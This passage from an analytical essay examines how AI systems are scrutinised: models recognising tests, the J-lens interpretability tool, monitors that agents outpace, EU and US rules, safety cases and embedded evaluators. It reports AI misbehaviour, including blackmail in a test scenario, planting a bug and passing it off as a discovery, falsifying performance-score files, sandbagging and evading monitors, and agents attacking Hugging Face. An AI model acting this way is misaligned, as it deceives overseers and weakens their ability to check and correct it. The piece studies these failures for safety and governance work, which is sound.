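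The mentions can't explain most of o3's improvement. Even if every extra mention prevented a covert action, that would account for only about 2 of the nearly 13 percentage points. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody can count those cases by reading what it wrote.

OpenAI ran an experimental training run that aimed only to make a model more capable, with no safety training. The share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2.0% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. Safety training therefore can't be the only cause of these mentions, and Apollo Research warned that future models might recognise tests much more often.

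All these situations were deliberate stress tests rather than ordinary use. The models often guessed wrongly what a test was for, and sometimes they guessed correctly and misbehaved anyway. Apollo Research didn't think the models of 2025 were capable of the most concerning kinds of scheming, but the problem remained a year later. OpenAI warned in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the new model was reliable across settings, and it listed test recognition among the reasons for caution.

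### Words that a model is ready to say

If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, someone has to look for that recognition inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, that sometimes makes this possible. They used it on models made by Anthropic.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, and each layer adjusts the list. After the last layer, a fixed table turns the numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token. Applying the same table to an earlier layer often gives nonsense, because the later layers have not yet put the numbers into the form the table requires.

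Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured how a small change in the numbers at a middle layer would change the numbers at the last layer, both for the same token and for later ones. They did this for 1,000 texts and averaged the results. In any single text, a number might lead to the word "fake" for reasons peculiar to that text. The average shows its general tendency to make the model say "fake", now or later. If *h* is the list of numbers at a middle layer and *W* is the fixed table, the calculation is

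J = average of ∂(last layer) ÷ ∂(middle layer)

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here "norm" puts the numbers on a standard scale and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per token. Adding 1 to the first number raises the score for "fake" by 3 on average, and adding 1 to the second raises the score for "code" by 1. If the middle layer holds 2 and 4, "fake" scores 6 and "code" scores 4 before rescaling. "Fake" comes first on the list, even if the model's next word is something else.

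In one example, a user wrote that he had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that his pain was gone. Before the user had asked for anything, the list included "unsafe" and "dangerous". When the researchers changed the dose to a standard 1,000 mg, it included "safe" instead.

They also used the lens on a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's email. The model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the model that day. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. An evaluator who knew only this might estimate that the model would attempt blackmail in fewer than 2% of such situations.

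But in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed whatever corresponded to 28 such words and word fragments from the middle layers and reran the test. The model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

This is better evidence than a list of words, because removing the words changed the behaviour. But the words might have had other uses. A model that can no longer represent "fake" may become more credulous generally, so we can't be sure that the whole effect came from recognising a test. In most of the altered runs the model still declined, often saying that blackmail is wrong.

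There is less evidence on how developers use such tools. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to scenarios from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to find a bug in some code, failed, and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model's text contained any hint of deception. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false figures.

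An auditor would find these readings useful, but a few chosen examples don't show how often the same words appear during honest work. Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks, ten of them dishonestly, and the lens flags nine of those ten and 1% of the honest tasks. Reviewers would read about 1,000 transcripts of honest work to find the nine dishonest ones. The examples also don't show that any decision to release a model has depended on the lens.

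A comparison with a second model gives stronger evidence. Researchers trained a model to cater to the biases of the software that graded it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. Even on neutral questions, such as 17 times 23, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, but they never appeared for a model without this training. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from ordinary entries such as "assistant" and "prompt".

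The lens also has more basic limits. It lists single tokens, so it can't show how ideas are connected, and it may miss an idea that has no one-token name. Some lists make no sense, and the first third of the layers give mostly noise. Models also do well-practised work without using the representations the lens reads. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to how people can describe a plan for where to go shopping, but not how their brains adjust their posture. The lens might miss a harmful habit for the same reason. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside other methods and don't claim that it is sufficient. A clean reading is a poor reason to release a model, even though a disturbing one can be a good reason to hold it back.

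### Agents that outrun their monitors

Outside checks can also fail because an agent works faster or more skilfully than the checks' designers expected. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

Permission controls can limit what a model does, but they are also software. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Controls that would stop a weaker model might not stop this one. Judging whether the controls are strong enough therefore requires knowing how capable the model is.

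Another reply is to have other software watch the agent. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's monitors review this reasoning along with the agent's actions. In the company's internal systems, alarms go to people who can stop the work. Written reasoning often shows more about why an agent did something than the finished work does, though it isn't the same as the model's internals.

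OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI had it try to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the trend deeply worried him because this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

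Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and it doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, and in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But if the flagging system relied partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the drop could have come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. Testers could check this by flagging both models again based only on their actions.

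A better monitor may not solve the problem. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) are sceptical of "AI guarding AI". Safety engineers worry about common mode failures, in which two supposedly separate safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. Two models that learned from the same data probably share some limitations, and two copies of one model almost certainly do. A second model can still catch many mistakes, but a developer shouldn't count it as an independent check without evidence that it makes different mistakes.

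OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that it is important to develop ways of auditing a model beyond reading its written reasoning. The J-lens is one candidate, although the blackmail test and the audits applied it to earlier models from another company.

### One model in many settings

A careful analysis of road closures in Google Maps took Google's engineers 26 hours. If 10,000 organisations built something on the same language model and each needed an analysis of that length, the work would take one engineer about 150 years, and an update to the model might mean repeating some of it. In practice, many organisations would do no analysis at all.

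McDermid and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, accept that engineers can't do this work by hand at such a scale and pace. They distinguish upstream safety, which concerns a general model before anyone has decided what it is for, from downstream safety, which concerns a particular system where people use it. For example, a developer works upstream when it tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a hospital works downstream when it asks what happens on a night shift if a summary leaves something out.

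Upstream work can't simply replace the missing downstream analyses. One of the researchers had advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the front wheels and the back axle, or only at the rear. Analysing every possible layout was harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more uses than a motor. Upstream results are also hard to interpret without knowing how the model will be used. Safety engineers may require a system to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, while some attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed tens of per cent of the time. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether even such a terrible-looking rate is acceptable depends on the use.

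They suggest that the two kinds of work could connect if developers identified "deviation classes", general ways in which a model can depart from what people intended, and engineers then asked what each would mean in a particular setting. One class is distributional shift, in which a model receives data unlike its training data. An engineer taking a self-driving car from France to Germany would ask whether the road signs differ, whether the same sign means the same thing, and whether it is the same size, since a smaller sign is harder to detect from a distance.

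Test recognition could be treated the same way. In a hypothetical case, the developer would tell a hospital how often its model recognises tests, and the hospital would ask whether the model might recognise the hospital's own trial on last month's records as a test. The developer can't answer that because it hasn't seen the trial, and the hospital wouldn't think to ask without the developer's warning.

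McDermid and colleagues would put both kinds of evidence into one safety case, with separate parts for the general model and the system around it. They treat the evidence as complementary, as O'Keefe does when he argues that the model is sometimes the right place to intervene. But they describe deviation classes as speculative, and nobody has yet shown that the classes would help a hospital find hazards it would otherwise miss.

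Some failures are also hard to see from any one setting. If 10,000 organisations use the same model, each can analyse its own system well without anyone noticing that all the systems share a flaw. McDermid and colleagues imagine the booking systems for every form of transport failing in the same way at once. A rail company can plan to send passengers to coaches if its own system fails, but that plan won't work if the coach company's system has failed too. The developer is much better placed than any of its customers to look for a shared flaw.

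Dobbe goes further and concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He thinks we can state safety goals only for a system in use, and must work back from them to what the model needs to do. If nobody has specified the use, calling the model safe has no clear meaning. He also argues that, in practice, AI enters more complex settings as developers make it more general, and those settings have hazards of their own. He answers "In some ways, yes" to his own question of whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe.

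Evidence about the model is still useful, even though the point about meaning is hard to dispute. It may show that a model is unfit for almost any use, although it can't show that a model is safe for every use. For example, if a developer finds that its model is secretly pleasing its graders, that matters to nearly every customer.

The practical claim is a reason for caution, but how strong a reason depends on what people would use instead. A form with fixed fields may be safer than a language model for recording allergies. For interpreting 200 pages of free-text notes, the alternative may be a tired doctor who reads only 20 pages. Dobbe's recommendation to use simpler tools in many safety-critical settings is strongest where a simpler tool can do the job.

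### Reasons owed to one person

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because a large model gave her a low score. The bank has checked that the scores predict repayment well and that error rates are similar across groups. She may still reasonably ask why it refused her. She might want to correct a mistake in her record, object to an improper reason, or find out what she needs to change before applying again.

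Good statistics about 100,000 applicants don't show what happened to one of them, just as an explanation to one defendant would not have shown the gap in the COMPAS scores. Unlike the objections about tests and capability, this one would apply even if the model were harmless on average and nobody doubted its results.

The bank can answer some of her questions without opening the model. If her record gives her income as £12,000 but she earns £21,000, the bank can correct the figure, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. It can test the effect of her postcode in the same way. But if changing the postcode changes the decision, the bank still doesn't know whether the model was using it as a guide to local house prices or to her race.

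If the model can write, the bank could ask it for its reasons, but the answer would be another output and might not accurately reflect what the model did. McDermid and colleagues raised this doubt about the written reasoning of o1, an earlier OpenAI model. A J-lens reading wouldn't help much either, since a list of single words is not a reason she could dispute.

For large models in 2026, inspection can't reliably provide the reasons that a person may be owed. A bank that used a short formula could tell an applicant exactly how much each item counted. If a bank owes its applicants that kind of answer, it has to consider the model's internals when it chooses the model, because by the time an applicant complains it may be too late to find the reasons.

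### A working rule

In all of these objections, a model could fail in a way that wrongs or harms someone, and the checks around it would miss the failure or find it too late. This suggests that scrutiny should go inside the model when the model is a point of trust and no independent check would catch its failure in time.

A check is independent if it would still work when the model is wrong, even if the model recognises the check or is very capable. As in an election audit, someone must also have the time and authority to correct the error. If the internals are as easy to read as a short formula, they are worth reading anyway.

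An analyst can identify failures to guard against without first looking inside the model. Like people who use STPA, she can ask what would happen if an alarm stayed silent, even if she doesn't know why it might. She can then check whether anything else would catch the failure.

The rule applies to particular failures rather than to whole models. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, and one summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. If the pharmacy's software checks every prescription against the original allergy record, it will catch a prescription for penicillin before the patient gets the drug, and the hospital doesn't need to know why the model left the allergy out.

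Now suppose the summary leaves out that a patient lives alone and can't climb stairs, and a doctor sends him home to a fourth-floor flat. If nothing else on the ward would catch the omission, then under the rule the hospital must look inside the model. But probably no current inspection method could assure the hospital that the model will never omit such a detail. A better response is to add a check, such as having a nurse ask every patient about their home before they leave. The question takes a minute or two and doesn't depend on the summary. Once nurses ask it reliably, the hospital no longer has to look inside the model for this failure.

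In the second case, an AI developer has an agent write the safety tests for the company's next model. The agent might deliberately write weak tests that miss a dangerous ability. Human reviewers may not have time to study every test, and a weak one can look finished. Planting defects might show how well the reviewers catch them, but a trial of the agent itself is less informative if the agent can recognise it. A monitoring model may have the same blind spots, and the agent's written reasoning may not show that it weakened the tests on purpose. The developer might not discover the missed ability until after releasing the model.

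In this case the rule does require scrutiny inside the model. The developer could use the J-lens at the points where the agent decides what to test, and compare the results with those from a model deliberately trained to write weak tests. It could also let outsiders examine how it trained the agent. In July 2026 Apollo Research called for third-party assessments of training runs to become a standard part of safety work. Signs of sabotage from either source would be enough to stop using the agent for this job. Even if neither source shows any, the developer still has no check that would catch the failure in time. Until it has one, it should have people write the tests, or give the agent only the parts that people can verify line by line.

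## Do laws and standards direct scrutiny to the whole system?

A developer that has an agent write its safety tests can decide for itself whether outsiders may see how it trained the agent. A law can take that decision away from the developer, and a public promise can at least make it awkward to refuse. By December 2026 AI companies faced several laws and had made several promises of this kind, but these direct scrutiny to very different things:

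| Measure | Main object | Who examines it | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model | The developer, then the European Commission's AI Office | Documents, then the model and its source code |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The AI system, and partly its use | Usually the supplier, then national authorities | Documents, data and tests, with source code as a last resort |
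| NIST framework | The AI system and the organisation | Any organisation that adopts it | Whatever the organisation gives its own staff |
| OpenAI's safety cases | A training run | OpenAI's staff and senior leaders | Internal records |
| Embedded evaluators | Models, tests and sometimes company practices | Outside researchers | Whatever the company agrees to |
| White House accord | The company's controls | An internal team, an outside evaluator and a board committee | Not specified |

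### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate duties for general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it against hostile use, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

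The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as ranking job applicants, judging whether someone can repay a loan or deciding who gets public benefits. The category also includes AI in products that already need an outside safety check, including many medical devices. The supplier must manage risks, check its data and design the system to keep logs. The organisation that uses the system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how it works and choose people with the competence, training and authority needed to oversee it. Public bodies and some private users, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system.

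Under the Act, national authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. This is roughly the order of inquiry that follows from Kroll's argument. The source code of a large learned model would reveal little by itself, however, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters.

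Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, but that awareness is a weak safeguard if flawed advice can mislead physicians who have taken a course on AI. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many mistakes overseers catch, the kind of evidence Green wanted from government agencies.

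Dividing duties between supplier and user can also leave a gap. Suppose the vendor of the ward's risk score changes the scale and describes the change in its new instructions. The hospital has appointed a trained nurse to oversee the score, but nobody there changes the threshold of 60. A regulator could later criticise the hospital for not following the instructions, but neither party has a clear duty to test the new version with the hospital's threshold before a patient depends on it.

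An amending law of July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to the listed uses and the second to AI in regulated products, which would probably include the ward's risk score. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The European duties in force in December 2026 therefore concern the model more than the setting where people use it, apart from bans on certain practices and some transparency rules.

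### American standards and state law

The broadest American document is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
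- fair, with harmful bias managed

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature", a line Chen and Metcalf quote in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. Most of the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI depend on more than the model. Accountability for a risk score, for example, requires a person or organisation that must answer for it. The framework also advises organisations to assign responsibility for risks, describe the setting and the people affected, measure the risks and act on them.

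NIST's framework covers much of the system, but NIST doesn't inspect the organisations that adopt it. A hospital could describe its ward thoroughly and discover the outdated threshold, or it could fill in the same headings in an afternoon and miss it.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, which the NIST framework does not require. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act deals with catastrophic risks from the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company handles risks under the California and EU laws. Its processes cover released models, but they cover internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from evading oversight. Which internal models a company covers matters because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal test.

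### Safety cases before training

A safety case, like the one Google DeepMind made about scheming, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author breaks that claim into smaller ones, so that a sceptical reader can see what evidence each depends on and where the argument might fail.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as long established in safety-critical industries but new to frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that frontier developers make these cases, but not the companies that build products on their models. Under this proposal, a developer would have to argue that its language model is safe enough, but a company that builds hospital software on the model would not.

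In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that scrutiny start long before release. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

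In the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how the review would work. The safety case would cover the model's training, the sandbox that contains it and the monitoring of its behaviour. A colleague would then look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. If nobody responded to a priority alarm within a set time, training would stop automatically.

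These guidelines cover people and procedures as well as the model. They name posts with a veto over training, which partly fills a gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in developers' published governance. The automatic pause may be the best part because, like an error budget, it takes effect without anyone having to argue for it. Kroll and colleagues warn that official critics can become a formality, and the dissenting report could too if reviewers routinely accept the training team's reply.

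OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. The company also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. This tests the containment directly, but OpenAI still builds the model and both writes and judges the safety case.

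### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that access like an employee's would let evaluators watch a model being developed, follow decisions about its use, talk to staff and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. Of the voluntary measures, embedded evaluation comes closest to examining the whole organisation.

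Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly.

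Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report and needs approval to publish. So when a company announces that it has "independent evaluators", it could mean either kind of arrangement.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their tasks:

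- Apollo Research has four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

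These are useful questions about models and safeguards, but thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Without those messages, an assessor could examine every test result and still not learn that staff had complained for weeks about a faulty alarm.

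Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Both companies were only starting, but by late November Anthropic had given one outside team broad access and OpenAI had given four teams narrower access.

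### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The companies agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee everything. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

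The accord extends scrutiny from the model to the company, up to the board. But the outside evaluator's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. In Leveson's terms, this is closer to reliability than to safety. Suppose a company monitors agents in its products but never intended to monitor those in its tests. An evaluator could truthfully report that monitoring works as intended while an agent in a test attacks another company.

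Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides no common auditor or single method of testing. Both may come later. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* mentions that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body by early 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a federal task force announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due in early February.

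OpenAI made a further proposal on 30 November. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the industry would agree on capability limits, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity doesn't measure whether anyone at the company responds to an alarm, though it may be a convenient way to compare models.

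### The policy case for a wider view

In a brief first published by the nonprofit research institute Data & Society in May 2024, Chen and Metcalf present sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis. Engineers still have to find out whether the code works, runs reliably in the laboratory and meets its specification. Policymakers then need to ask what surrounds the technology, what problem it can actually solve, and who has power over whom.

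Sepsis Watch, a machine learning program at Duke University Hospital, illustrates the first question. Its designers had modelled the diagnostic authority of physicians, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of handling the program and interpreting its output. The clinical diagram that Rismani and colleagues drew also left out the nurse. At Duke, staff had to invent new ways of working together before the program could be useful, so evaluating the model alone would have missed much of what made it succeed.

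The second question is whether to use the technology at all. To reduce fraud and waste, US lawmakers in 2016 required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to use an app that tracked their location and activities. But much of an aide's work can't be divided into tasks and timed. Aides found the app burdensome and felt watched, and Chen and Metcalf conclude that it made care worse. More accurate location data would not have solved these problems.

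OpenAI's effort to make an early language model less toxic illustrates the third question. The company needed labelled examples of harmful text, so an outsourcing firm in Kenya had poorly paid workers read and label material that included sexual abuse and violence. The resulting filter protected users by shifting some of the harm to these workers, who are not usually considered part of the product.

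The main consequence for policy is that responsibility doesn't end when a developer releases its product. The examples make this persuasive, but Chen and Metcalf chose them to illustrate sociotechnical analysis, so the examples don't show how often it would lead to better policy than a good technical review with some common sense about users.

For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed public professionals about the risks of machine learning and compared their answers with expectations from systems theory. They found several things missing: explicit safety goals and limits, wider institutional factors in the design, structures for controlling safety, and attention to how systems drift towards higher risk.

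In a benefits office, the use of a score could drift over time. Officials might start by using it to decide the order in which they read files. A year later, with fewer staff, they might read only the files with high scores. The model would be unchanged, but nobody would read a file with a low score. An approval from the first year would no longer apply to how the office uses the score.

Interviews can reveal what professionals don't think to mention, but an office may have a control that nobody mentioned. The comparison also starts from a theory of which factors matter, so it can't independently prove that addressing those factors prevents harm. It gives officials specific gaps to look for, which helps address a common complaint about the approach.

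### Is it too vague and too costly?

Chen and Metcalf argue that "sociotechnical" refers to an empirical method for explaining a technology's results, and that it is not a synonym for "messy" or a label for whatever is too hard. They partly agree with the complaint that the word can mean almost anything. They find that governments and companies often leave it undefined, and that some technologists use it to dismiss social problems they consider outside their job.

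A method still needs to produce something an inspector can enforce. "Consider the social context" is unworkable as a legal duty because a supplier can always claim to have considered it. An inspector could enforce a rule that the sepsis screen must show the age of its readings, and an analyst might find the need for that rule only by studying the ward. Studying the whole system is most useful for deciding which specific duties to write. It can't remove the need for judgement, but courts already rely on judgement when they decide whether a doctor took reasonable care.

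The objection about cost is harder to answer. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating frontier AI. A small hospital can't spend that much, but it can test a new version of its risk score on last month's patients before adopting it, which might take a day. The EU AI Act also limits the expense by reserving its heavier duties for uses where mistakes can seriously harm people.

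The cost of redress for Horizon should be compared with the cost of examining all the systems that seemed equally important in 1999. Supporters could point out that almost any audit looks cheap beside the cost of redress, but that comparison relies on hindsight. Examining all those systems might still have been worth the money, though the Horizon figure doesn't prove it.

### Who draws the boundary, and who gets in?

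A company that sets the scope of its own examination can leave out whatever is most likely to embarrass it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this objection to OpenAI's programme. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

The EU Act has a milder form of the same problem. A supplier's description of its system's intended use helps determine whether the system counts as high-risk. For some listed uses, the supplier can also conclude that its own system poses no significant risk, as long as it documents why. Regulators can challenge that conclusion only if they notice it.

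One remedy is to let the examiner choose what to examine within a scope that both the examiner and the company publish. METR may set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and Apollo Research will publish which questions it couldn't assess. Readers can then see some of what is missing. A stronger remedy would be a law that sets a minimum scope, for example by requiring every audit to include internal tests. The company could then add to that minimum but not remove anything from it.

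Outsiders also need to know what happens inside that boundary. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless it confirms the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest, which offers some protection. But if a manager ignored an alarm, an employee's account may be the only evidence.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Anthropic says some of its information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. But evaluators can often work under confidentiality rules, and the need to keep a model's design secret doesn't justify hiding who received an alarm. Letting a company choose its own evaluator is harder to justify than limiting access. NDTV reports that experts worry about this at Anthropic and OpenAI.

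Access isn't enough if investigators have too much to read. Mother Jones reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security practitioner Jacob Krell says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", though he would still rather have them than not. Six people could investigate a few points of trust thoroughly, but their report shouldn't be presented as covering the whole company.

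Courts can force companies to disclose internal records. Litigation brought out Fujitsu's lists of known errors in Horizon, for example, but lawsuits usually start after the harm and can take years. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested these allegations yet.

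### When audits turn into paperwork

If auditors check only whether the right documents exist, companies will learn to produce documents. Annual audits, such as those under Illinois's SB 315, also leave long gaps. Anthropic disclosed the breaches from its misconfigured tests up to four months after the first of those tests. An annual audit would have had at most about a one-in-three chance of falling within that period. A later auditor might have found the breaches in the records, but too late to prevent them.

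Testing the controls in operation would help. An auditor could plant a forbidden connection in a test environment without warning the staff, then measure how long it takes for an alarm to sound and for someone to stop the run. If the procedure requires a response within ten minutes and nobody responds for two days, the test will expose the failure even if the paperwork is good. OpenAI and METR have already run an exercise to stress-test monitors. Random dates would make such trials harder to prepare for, and automatic pauses would protect the company between visits.

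This trial can't completely replace documents. A planted connection tests whether staff follow the procedure, but an auditor needs the record of earlier decisions to learn why the company chose that procedure or rejected a safer one. The trial also tests only the failures the auditor thought of.

### Whose losses count?

All these measures depend on an earlier choice about which outcomes are unacceptable. The White House accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, along with models that hack into systems. It doesn't list wrongly refused bank loans, which the EU Act covers through its rules on credit scoring, so an audit can fully comply with the accord without checking for them.

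Politicians make some of these choices through the wording of standards. Chen and Metcalf report that two European Parliament committees wanted AI standards to take account of risks to fundamental rights, the environment and society as a whole, but negotiators rejected this wording. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the NIST framework. An organisation that follows a revised framework may never measure a harm that the earlier version mentioned.

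Inside an organisation, the analyst or her manager usually chooses what counts as a loss. The EU AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to identify the groups they might harm, but it doesn't require them to ask those groups what they would consider a loss. Chen and Metcalf suggest that the lawmakers behind the home care app might have asked Medicaid patients what they needed at home. They also want workers to have more say over the technology they use. If the lawmakers had asked the aides too, they might have learned before 2016 that a list of tasks leaves out work such as spending an hour calming a confused patient.
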